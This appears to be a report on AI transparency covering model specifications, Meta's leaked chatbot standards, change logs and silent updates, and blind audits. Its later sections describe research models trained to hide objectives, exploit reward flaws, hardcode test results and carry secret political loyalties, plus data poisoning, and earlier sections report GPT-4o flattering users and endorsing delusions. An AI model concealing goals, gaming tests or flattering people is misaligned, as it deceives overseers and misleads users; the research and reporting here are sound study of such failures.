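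The example exaggerates, because real reward models also reward accuracy and other qualities that work against flattery. Instructions that stressed warmth had a much smaller effect in the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. Guidelines for raters also don't cover other sources of reward, such as the thumbs-up clicks that OpenAI added before GPT-4o began flattering people.

### What companies publish and what raters receive

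In 2022, OpenAI published excerpts from its guidelines for the contractors who rated its models' answers. The excerpts appear in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI asked the contractors to put helpfulness first when rating answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Readers could therefore see that OpenAI had trained the model on one priority and graded it on another, which they could not have learned from a list of the company's values.

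Google has gone further and, since 2015, has published the full guidelines for the people who rate its search results. Google uses their ratings to judge whether a change to the search engine is an improvement, but the ratings don't directly move a page up or down.

AI developers have mostly not followed this example. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores them on whether they disclose the instructions they give to data workers, and its first edition, in 2023, found every company opaque about data labor. Wan and colleagues report that the average score across all topics fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

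Behavior specifications are easier to find than feedback guidelines. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024 and later released it into the public domain, with the source text and some test prompts in a public repository. The spec sets hard limits that users can't override and defaults that they can, and it includes sample answers marked as compliant or violations. Anthropic's 2023 constitution was a list of principles for training Claude. A much longer version from January 2026 also explains the reasons for its principles.

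OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation". The Spec leaves out training methods, product features such as memory, and some finer distinctions in internal policy. A rater choosing between two borderline answers needs those distinctions, so they must exist elsewhere.

A developer that uses models as raters can give them the specification itself as a guideline. Outsiders still can't tell from the public text which passages the developer used or what it added.

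### Meta's leaked chatbot standards

In August 2025 Reuters obtained "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a working guideline of more than 200 pages that Meta had never meant to publish. It defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. Global News published Reuters' account in *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

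| Subject | What the standards accepted | What they ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Romantic or sensual conversation, and remarks on a child's attractiveness | Describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable |
| Race | An argument, on request, that Black people are less intelligent than white people | Hate speech in general |
| False stories | A false claim about a living person's health, with a note that it is untrue | The same claim without the note |
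| Violent images | Adults, even elderly ones, being punched or kicked | Death and gore |

*The Wall Street Journal* had already found in April 2025 that the chatbots took part in sexual role-play with users of all ages, according to a Reuters article republished by DZRH News, *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). But conversations with a chatbot can't show whether it is breaking its maker's rules or following them. The leaked standards resolved much of that question, because they listed romantic conversation with a child as acceptable.

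Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages about children erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, which he said prohibit content that sexualizes children. He conceded that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. According to the document, however, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards, which makes it hard to believe that the passages were a simple mistake.

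The standards described what Meta considered tolerable, not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". They also don't show how much any passage affected the training, so they can't prove that a particular conversation resulted from them.

Outsiders also couldn't check the correction, because Meta declined to share the new version. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters flagged. Willison wrote that he understood why such a document was confidential, but that documents like it are some of the best available sources on how these systems can be expected to behave.

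### The inquiries that followed

Officials reacted within days. On August 15, US Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation into whether Meta had misled the public or regulators about its safeguards (*Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, 2025). He demanded every draft and final version of the standards, the guidelines for evaluators, and records of who had changed the rules, when and why. An outsider would need much the same documents to diagnose a change in a chatbot's behavior. In a letter on a U.S. Senate website, Senator Edward Markey pointed out that Meta had used the guidelines internally and revised them only when Reuters exposed them.

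Brazil gave Meta 72 hours to remove sexual chatbots with childlike personas, according to PPC Land. On August 25, 44 state attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies about chatbots' sexual conversations with children. *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (Tennessee Attorney General's Office, 2025) cites the Meta documents as a reason for the letter. In September the FTC (2025) ordered seven companies, including Meta, to explain how they approve chatbot characters and test for harm to children. The FTC described this as a study with no specific law enforcement purpose, and its announcement did not mention the leak.

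Internal messages that New Mexico obtained for a lawsuit against Meta became public in January 2026. They show that in January 2024 Meta's head of child safety policy objected to letting adults create romantic companions that posed as minors. Two months later, one employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls and that the team in charge of the chatbots had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive.

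The filing contained no messages written by Zuckerberg. Stone accused the state of cherry-picking and said the documents showed Zuckerberg directing that sexually explicit chatbots not be available to younger users. Shortly before the messages came out, Meta had removed teenagers' access to its AI companions until it could build a new version.

The leak therefore helped bring about a correction that Meta's public policies had not. A law requiring companies to publish their guidelines might not reveal passages like these, since a company that expects the public to read its guidelines would probably leave such passages out. The law would still have worked if the company also stopped giving raters these instructions, but if the company passed them on by other means, the published guidelines would be false.

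If a company published a false version of its feedback guidelines, many people would know, because it has to give the real ones to everyone who applies them. A contractor could compare the public version with her own instructions, though she would need legal protection to report a difference. The risk of exposure is smaller when models do the rating, since only a few engineers may see the instructions.

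### Testing models against their specifications

Anyone with access to a chatbot can test it against a published specification. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) deliberately sets a low bar by testing whether a developer's models follow its specification when one of its own models is the judge.

The researchers divided three documents into 118 statements and used GPT-4.1 to write questions testing each one. They kept 20 questions per statement, or 2,360 in all, and put them to 16 models from six developers. They then used a judge model to assess whether each answer complied.

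| Developer | Document | Statements | Answers that its own judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its 2023 constitution | 49 | 82% |
| OpenAI | Its Model Spec | 46 | 76% |
| Google | Rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022 | 23 | 64% |

Google's score is not evidence that the company broke a promise, because the Sparrow rules were for a different chatbot. The researchers chose questions that would draw out both good and bad answers, so the other scores don't mean that Claude or ChatGPT breaks its rules in a fifth or a quarter of ordinary conversations.

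A model might overlook faults it shares with the model it is judging, but the scores were similar when the researchers averaged the verdicts of three judges from different companies. More surprisingly, Anthropic's models followed OpenAI's specification better overall than OpenAI's own models did. Anthropic presumably did not train Claude on its competitor's rules, so a high score doesn't prove that a specification caused the behavior.

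Some low scores resulted from badly worded rules. OpenAI's rule on imminent harm required the model to admit its lack of expertise and offer only generic safety advice. Judges therefore failed models that explained how to perform CPR, although the person in danger needed it. Someone who saw only the scores would think the models ignored emergencies.

Under another rule, refusals should usually be one sentence long, and Claude did badly because its refusals were longer. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI changed its rule on refusals in September 2025 to encourage more helpful and transparent answers. Some of the failed answers might have passed a few months later, so a score means little unless the tester names the version of the specification.

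### Contradictions in the rules

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for faults in the text of model specifications. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations. Models then wrote requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair. In one request, a user wanted a paragraph telling his board, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing would definitely halve costs.

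The researchers put these requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favored each value, and measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores. They counted 1.5 or more as high, which is the deviation if six answers score 6 and the other six score 3. Of about 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

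They then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, using a majority vote of three judges. The table shows the results for 1,000 requests of each type. An answer failed if the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Requests | All five models passed | At least one failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
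| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column is the most informative. If five models answer in very different ways and the judges reject every answer, the rules may conflict in a way that leaves no acceptable answer. Zhang and colleagues found such conflicts when they read the cases. Some requests could serve either legitimate research or a dangerous purpose. Helping would break a safety rule, and refusing would break the rule to "assume best intentions".

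All five models also refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers count this as a violation because, under the Model Spec, models should present views from across the spectrum of opinion. But models should also be factually accurate, and a reader can't easily tell which rule should take priority, so the refusal could be a defect or a design choice.

The judges also disagreed often. Any two of them reached the same verdict on 68 to 77 percent of answers, and their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. One judge accepted it because it contained nothing false, while another rejected it because leaving out established science made it inaccurate. The researchers checked the disagreements and attribute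 most of them to different readings of the text, though some may be errors by the judges.

The requests were deliberately hard, so the failure rates don't describe normal use. Three of the five researchers were at Anthropic or in its fellowship program. The team tested OpenAI's specification because it was the only detailed one available at the time. By publishing it, OpenAI opened itself to criticism that more secretive companies avoided.

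### Intent and conduct

A specification is evidence of how a developer wants its models to behave, but training may not produce that behavior. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models depart from the Model Spec. It usually writes the text to describe behavior up to three months ahead, so training may lag. Training can also teach the wrong thing by accident, and it can't cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

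Anthropic's research suggests that this last problem is serious. Jack Lindsey, of the company's interpretability team, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the test score but did not improve the results of separate audits.

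Two companies could therefore publish the same specification but, by training differently, produce models that behave differently. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's own suite of tests for whether models follow its specification. OpenAI says that newer models score better and that most of the improvement is real. But developers can train on published test cases, so outsiders should write new questions for each round of testing.

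### Defects, design choices and broken promises

Even an imperfect specification lets outsiders check a bad answer against the developer's own rules. Since December 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec has said that ChatGPT should refuse sexualized role-play with teenagers. If a tester posing as a 15-year-old gets ChatGPT to take part, she has found a defect by OpenAI's own standard. The reporters who tested Meta's chatbots in April 2025 could not make this comparison because they did not have Meta's working rules.

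If a model's behavior matches the specification, critics know to challenge the policy, since there is no training fault to fix. They cannot use the specification to find the cause of a defect, which could lie in any layer of the system.

A false public statement can also have legal consequences. Ortutay and Huamani (2026) report in *Yes, Mark Zuckerberg’s social media products are harmful for children* that a New Mexico jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements, among other violations of consumer law, and imposed a $375 million penalty. Meta said it would appeal. The state's investigators had posed as children on Meta's platforms and recorded what happened, so they could compare the company's claims with evidence of its conduct.

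In August 2026, Meta agreed to a proposed $17 billion settlement with 51 attorneys general. The settlement still needed court approval, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office. OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) reports that the terms bar Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features and require an independent auditor who can speak directly to the attorneys general.

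Both cases were mainly about social media, but chatbots may be next. Whitford and Miller (2026) report in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement* that Colorado's attorney general called chatbots "a comparable concern" on the day of the settlement. In November, West Virginia sued Snap, the maker of Snapchat, alleging that it had misled families about safety and rushed its My AI chatbot to minors without adequate testing. Bot Mutiny (2026) stresses in *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat and Its My AI Chatbot* that these claims are still unproven in court.

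A behavior specification would probably be a weaker basis for a lawsuit than a plain claim that a product is safe. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as partly a target and explicitly does not claim that its models already meet it perfectly. This honest caveat makes it hard to present a single bad answer as a broken promise.

Some passages are firmer because they concern OpenAI's own conduct. For example, the company commits never to use system messages in products such as ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. OpenAI writes those messages, so it could not blame a breach on unpredictable training. But it does not publish ChatGPT's system messages, so this is one of the hardest commitments for outsiders to check.

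### Vague wording, gaming and trade secrets

Critics could reasonably call many specifications too vague to test. A rule to be objective gives little basis for judging an answer if readers disagree about what objectivity requires. By OpenAI's own standard, two readers should be able to agree on whether an answer clearly follows or breaks a good rule, except in borderline cases. The judges' disagreements show that the Model Spec often falls short of this standard and where it needs more examples.

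Meta's standards were much more specific than a typical public policy, because contractors had to apply them to particular answers. Developers could therefore make their specifications clearer by publishing some of the worked examples they already give to raters.

Detailed rules can help people who want to get around them. Website owners study Google's rater guidelines in the hope of ranking higher, and someone who knows a chatbot's exact limits could word a request to stay just inside them. This risk is a good reason to withhold details about, say, biological weapons, as long as the company marks what it has left out. But it does not justify hiding whether a chatbot may flirt with a child, because parents need to know and secrecy does not make the child safer.

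Companies may also regard their guidelines as trade secrets. The guidelines have some commercial value because they record what a company has learned about the answers people like. But a competitor that copied them would still need the ratings, the reward model and the training methods. OpenAI lets anyone reuse its Model Spec, which suggests that it sees little danger in revealing its general aims. The detailed instructions to raters are probably worth more to a competitor. A developer could show those to an auditor in confidence and publish the rules that affect users' safety, along with the date of each revision.

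## Change logs and version records

Most of the disclosures discussed so far describe a model at one point in time. To explain why its behavior changed, outsiders also need to know what the company altered and when, which a change log records. OpenAI publishes release notes for the models in ChatGPT and a *Changelog* for its API. Anthropic has published long accounts of its worst faults.

### What can change while the name stays the same

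A user who picks a model from a menu is choosing a name. The company can alter a good deal behind it.

| What changes | How it can affect the answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training can change almost any behavior | OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025 |
| System prompt | New instructions can change the tone or content | xAI's edits to Grok's prompt in 2025 |
| Safety filters | Software can block or interrupt an answer | OpenAI's monitoring can stop a GPT-6 Astra conversation for review |
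| Default reasoning effort | A model that thinks for less time is faster but may make more mistakes | OpenAI's cuts to GPT-5.2's thinking time in early 2026 |
| Numerical precision | Rounding the weights makes a model cheaper to run but can make it less accurate | Together AI, which runs other developers' models, disclosed in 2024 that it did this |
| Routing | The request goes to a different model or server | In October 2025 OpenAI began sending some sensitive conversations to GPT-5 Instant instead of a slower reasoning model |

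### What a useful entry contains

A log entry is most useful for diagnosis if it gives the date, the component that changed, the reason, the expected effect and the share of users affected. With the date, a researcher knows which answers to compare. The component suggests a possible cause, and she can test for the expected effect. She needs the share because her account may not be among those affected. Bagchi and colleagues found that outsiders still lack the dates of most of Facebook's emergency feed changes in 2020.

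OpenAI dates nearly all its entries. The table compares five dated ones on the other four points.

| Entry | Component | Reason | Expected effect | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 12, 2024 | Not given | Users tended to prefer the new version | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-4o, April 25, 2025 | Memory, otherwise vague | Not given | Better at science and math, "more proactive" | Not given |
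| GPT-5.2 Instant, January 22, 2026 | System prompt | Not given | More conversational | Not given |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, February 4, 2026 | Thinking time | Users preferred faster answers | Faster answers | Not given |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, September 25, 2026 | Image encoding | A bug | Better results on visual tasks | Not given |

The entries have become more specific. In August 2024, OpenAI wrote that it would like to explain exactly how the new answers differed, but that how to measure and communicate such differences was still a research problem. That is a fair reason to be vague about the effect, but it doesn't excuse leaving out which component changed, since OpenAI must have known that.

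Some entries also come late. OpenAI first cut GPT-5.2's thinking time on January 10 and disclosed it in the release notes 25 days later. It had also accidentally cut thinking time for the Extended setting, which people choose when they want more careful reasoning. A user who noticed worse answers in mid-January would have found no explanation in the release notes.

The September 2026 entry is more helpful because it includes a recommendation that developers who use images rerun their tests. But it doesn't give the date the bug began. OpenAI had released both models only three days earlier, so the bug may have been there from the start.

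### GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025

In its release note of April 25, 2025, OpenAI described "subtle changes" to how GPT-4o responded, which would guide conversations "toward productive outcomes". Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that day that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". According to Neowin (2025), OpenAI published no new benchmark scores with the update and released it only in ChatGPT, not in the API.

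Users soon noticed that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea they gave it. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it even supported delusions and destructive plans. Users could see this by reading and sharing its answers, but they could not find out what had caused it. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had also concluded that something was wrong, and it withdrew the update over the next two days.

On April 29, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI then blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". It mentioned users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks only as something it generally used in training. Three days later, it disclosed that the update had introduced the clicks as a new reward. Someone who had read only the first explanation might reasonably have thought that OpenAI had misjudged how much weight to give an existing signal.

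The second explanation also described what OpenAI knew before the launch and why it went ahead, which no one could have learned by questioning ChatGPT. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its launch process, and it decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers' doubts.

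A better entry on April 24 could have read: "New training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Changes to memory. More recent data." A researcher who knows that people tend to click thumbs-up when a chatbot agrees with them could have started testing for flattery that day, even though OpenAI had not foreseen the problem and the entry would not have warned of it.

OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates from then on, and to explain their known limitations. Its record has been mixed. An entry on a voice update in June 2025 listed known limitations, including occasional sounds resembling advertisements, but the 2026 entries for updates to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 Instant list none. The release notes mention one update to o4-mini only because OpenAI withdrew it less than a week after deployment, when automated monitoring found more content flags.

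### Anthropic's faults in 2025 and 2026

In August and September 2025, many users complained that Claude was getting worse, and some accused Anthropic of cutting quality to save money. Anthropic denied this and blamed three faults in its infrastructure, which InfoQ (2025) describes:

- A routing error affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on August 31.
- A misconfiguration on some servers corrupted the output of three models, for between four days and just over a week.
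- A bug in a compiler, the software that translates code into machine instructions, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The users were right that quality had fallen. But the faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted it was slow to notice the faults.

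Anthropic explained the incident in stages. A notice quoted by Willison (2025) on September 9 described one bug as affecting some requests to Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's running record of the incident, shows that the company added Opus 3 to the affected models on September 12 and published a full technical account on September 17. Between September 9 and 12, someone using Opus 3 could have wrongly ruled out the bug.

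An ordinary change log would not have listed these faults, because a company can't log a bug it doesn't know about. A log that included changes to servers and their software might at least have given outsiders some dates to compare. Outsiders could also compare answers at busy and quiet times to partly test Anthropic's statement that it never lowers quality because of demand, though this would not show what the company intended.

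Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives a similar account from April 2026. It traces about a month of complaints, mainly about the company's programming tool, to three changes.

| Dates in 2026 | What Anthropic changed | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | It lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
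| March 26 to April 10 | A bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive, and probably used up people's usage limits faster |
| April 16 to April 20 | It added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers | Claude wrote worse code |

Anthropic had announced the lower reasoning effort inside Claude Code, so users could connect it with the worse answers and change the setting back. Users had little chance of diagnosing the bug, which had passed several code reviews and automated tests. Two unrelated experiments made it hard for even Anthropic's staff to reproduce, and they needed more than a week to find the cause.

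Anthropic found the effect of the prompt line by removing lines from the prompt and running a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop. Outsiders could have run the same kind of experiment if Anthropic published Claude Code's prompt, but it does not.

None of the 2026 changes affected Anthropic's API, and OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o only in ChatGPT. A researcher who monitored the models through the companies' APIs would have found nothing wrong in either case.

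### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher suspects that an update has made a chatbot praise weak business plans more often. She gives the old and new versions many such plans and compares how often each version praises them. By convention, she accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change. The number of prompts she needs for each version is about

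n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of plans that the old and new versions praise. The factor 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which comes from the two risks she has chosen. For a rise from 5 to 10 percent, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 prompts per version.

| Change | Prompts per version |
|---|---|
| Praise rises from 20% to 70% | 12 |
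| Praise rises from 5% to 10% | 430 |
| Coding tasks solved fall from 80% to 77% | 2,900 |
| Praise rises from 5% to 10%, but only in 16% of requests | 12,500 |

Ordinary users will notice a change as large as the first one without statistics. The last row shows why a log should include the share of requests affected. If a fault reaches only 16 percent of requests, as Anthropic's routing error did at its worst, the overall rate of praise rises from 5 to 5.8 percent, and the researcher needs about 29 times as many prompts. If she knew which users or servers had the fault, she could test those and would again need only 430 prompts.

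Without a log, she also doesn't know which day to test, so she has to test every day, which produces many false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year to about 5 percent, she would have to divide the threshold by 365 and use about 1,190 prompts a day, or more than 430,000 a year. With a dated entry, she can run one comparison with about 860 prompts, if she can still get answers from the old version.

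Even a clear difference can be hard to interpret. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that between March and June of that year GPT-4 had become far worse at identifying prime numbers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that all the numbers in the test were prime. A model that switched from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always answering "not prime" would get the same scores without losing any ability. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that the two versions were openly different, although the study is sometimes cited as proof of silent changes.

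### Detecting changes that nobody announced

The first large test for silent differences compared companies with one another, rather than one company's service over time. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, and many companies run them for customers. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) checked whether customers were getting the model Meta had released. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular company.

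The researchers gave each endpoint 25 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs to continue, ten times each, and gave the same openings to a reference copy of the model that they ran themselves. For the smaller models, they also used coding and general questions. Software counted how often two answers had the same character in the same position. An endpoint failed if its answers resembled the reference copy's answers less than answers from the same source resembled each other, by more than chance would explain.

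Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed, including all of Perplexity's. Some differed from Meta's model about as much as an entirely different model would. Each test cost less than a dollar. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the team did not share its results with any of the companies before publication.

A failed test does not prove that a company served a worse model, because the answers can differ without being less accurate. It also can't show why they differ. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed technical shortcuts that could alter the answers.

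Newer methods of detecting model changes are cheap enough to run all the time. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token before choosing one, and some APIs reveal the highest of these probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and watched for shifts in the probabilities. They fluctuate even when nobody has changed anything, partly because a server processes each request together with other people's. The team therefore counted a shift only if it was at least 12 standard deviations above the usual level.

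The team found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. All but three involved models with public weights, which users might expect to be especially stable. The team asked some of the companies what had happened. Fireworks AI and xAI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a method that doesn't need the probabilities. They look for prompts where a model is almost equally likely to start its response with either of two words. At the lowest randomness setting, an unchanged model keeps alternating between the two words, while a slightly altered one tends to produce only one of them. Hourly monitoring would cost about 50 cents per endpoint per year.

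In 23 days of daily checks, this method found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. The researchers could explain one of them using Together AI's public change log. On January 29, the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. Without the log, the researchers would have known only that something had changed. Another entry in the log might also explain two of the other changes, but they could not confirm this.

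Alarms like these are also the best available check on a log. If several testers detect a lasting change on a day with no entry, the log is probably incomplete. The missing change may be harmless, because new hardware can also set off an alarm. A company could fairly object to publishing every adjustment to its servers, but it could run the same tests on its own service and log only the changes that set off an alarm.

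Companies can also make monitoring harder. GPT-6 Astra does not reveal its probabilities or let users adjust the randomness, so neither method would work on it as designed. OpenAI may have had good reasons for this, since researchers have used such probabilities to uncover confidential details of a model's design. A less honest company could recognize the testers' prompts and send back stored answers. If a model's weights are public, testers can also run their own copy for comparison. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that uses such a copy to check whether an endpoint's word choices are as likely as they should be.

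### Fixed versions and retired models

Many companies let developers choose a fixed version of a model, which is called version pinning. The lack of alarms at OpenAI's endpoints is decent evidence that the company generally keeps these versions stable. But pinning usually fixes the weights and not everything around them. For example, OpenAI's image bug and its repair changed how well GPT-6 Sol and Luna understood pictures, although the models' names stayed the same.

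OpenAI also offers developers a moving label, "chat-latest", which points to a recent ChatGPT model. OpenAI's change log records updates to the label in August and October 2026 but not how the new models differ from the old ones. A researcher who wants to compare them has to save answers before each update, and she can't predict when one will happen.

People who use ChatGPT itself have less control. In 2026, OpenAI gave them 15 days' notice before removing GPT-4o, 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3. It made no changes to its API at those times, so developers already using these models there kept them. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 in March, it automatically continued existing conversations on newer models. Someone who noticed a different tone in an old conversation would have needed the release notes to know why.

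Once a model is withdrawn, outsiders can no longer test the log's entries about it. The flattering version of GPT-4o was available for about four days. Saved conversations can still prove that it flattered people and roughly when it began doing so. But a researcher who doubts OpenAI's explanation can't put new questions to that version or retrain it with the thumbs-up reward removed.

OpenAI says it retires older models because few people use them and it wants to focus on newer ones. A model withdrawn for a fault could also harm people if it stayed on general release. Neither is a strong reason to stop a few researchers from querying a withdrawn version for another year, since they would use little computing power and know about the fault.

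The researchers would also need to know that they had the right model. A company could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each version's weights on the day it releases them. This is a short code calculated from the file, and it would almost certainly change if the company altered the weights. An inspector with access to the weights could recalculate the code to confirm that the company had not substituted another version. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the model's design.

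## What auditors find with different kinds of access

An inspector with access to a model's weights could confirm its version and also look inside the model for the cause of a behavior. If she had the training data too, she could search that. Researchers have tested how much such access helps by running blind audits, in which one team trains a model to misbehave in a particular way and another team tries to find out what is wrong with it. The organizers know the answer, so they can check the auditors' findings against it, which is rarely possible with a commercial chatbot.

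### The blind audit of March 2025

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They had trained a model to exploit flaws in how training rewards its answers, and then to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three teams found it, and the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not.

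*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that direct questions never revealed the model's hidden objective under realistic conditions. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into concepts that people can interpret, could reveal it.

The fourth team's failure is weak evidence on its own. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, the black-box team still had a one in four chance of being the one that failed. The result also can't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more.

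Anthropic later gave the same challenge to AI agents, which can repeat an audit many times without remembering the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the objective in 13 percent of runs. It often fixated on an early guess, and pooling the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42 percent. Anthropic found that both the data search and the interpretability tools were key to finding the objective. Anthropic had also developed the agent on this challenge, so the agent might do worse on a new one.

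Access to training data may have helped auditors more than usual here. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) credits Marks and colleagues with inspiring one of its methods, training a model on documents that describe the behavior it is meant to have. An auditor who searches such documents could find the hidden behavior almost spelled out. But when a chatbot learns flattery from users' thumbs-up clicks, its training data contains no such description.

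### Audits by AI agents

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models to compare auditing tools on a larger scale. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers trained some models on documents about the behavior and others on conversations that demonstrated it, then trained all of them not to reveal it.

An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model and write the model's system prompt. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right, which is a generous standard.

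| Extra tool | Access it needs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing program | Chat | 30.9% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | Control over the exact text the model receives | 51.6% |
| Making the model write the user's messages | Control over the exact text the model receives | 53.2% |
| Making the model continue plain text, outside any chat | Control over the exact text the model receives | 58.0% |
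| Steering the model's internal activity toward honesty | Weights | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques worked no better than ordinary chat. Researchers call these techniques black-box methods, but they need more access than an app like ChatGPT gives its users.

The tools that needed the weights helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had weaker training against confessing. They raised the average success rate on these models from 40 to 47 percent. On models with stronger training against confessing, they did slightly worse than chat alone.

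Weights may still be useful to an auditor, because the agent often misused what it found. One audited model cheated on impossible programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results. An interpretability tool pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent or a human expert might have followed the clue. The comparison also didn't include a tool for searching the training data, so it can't show how much one would have helped.

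The agent could detect some behaviors without special access. It reliably detected flattery by chatting with the models, because they flattered people in ordinary replies. It rarely caught models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, because it would have had to think to pose as a researcher. When the agent made two of these models write the user's messages, the models wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then found the favoritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on the other. None of the interpretability tools helped it find this favoritism.

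### Behaviors designed to stay hidden

Lamerton and Roger trained models to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, that would benefit a particular politician. The models did this about 70 percent of the time when a user already held extreme views that favored the politician, and behaved normally with other users.

Auditors using five black-box techniques found nothing when they knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, or when they also knew which kind of user triggered it. Once they knew the name of the politician the model was loyal to, the techniques worked in at most 17 percent of attempts. An outsider who doesn't suspect a particular politician would therefore probably miss the loyalty.

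Checking the training data worked better. The researchers drew 100 conversations at random and had an AI model rate how concerning each one was. This identified planted conversations even when they made up only about 3 percent of the data, or about three in a sample of 100, though less precisely than when there were more of them.

The method would be much less useful against the 250 planted documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment, which made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. If the planted documents were of average length, a random sample of 100 documents would have about a 1 in 6,000 chance of including even one. An auditor would have to check nearly all the data or know what to search for.

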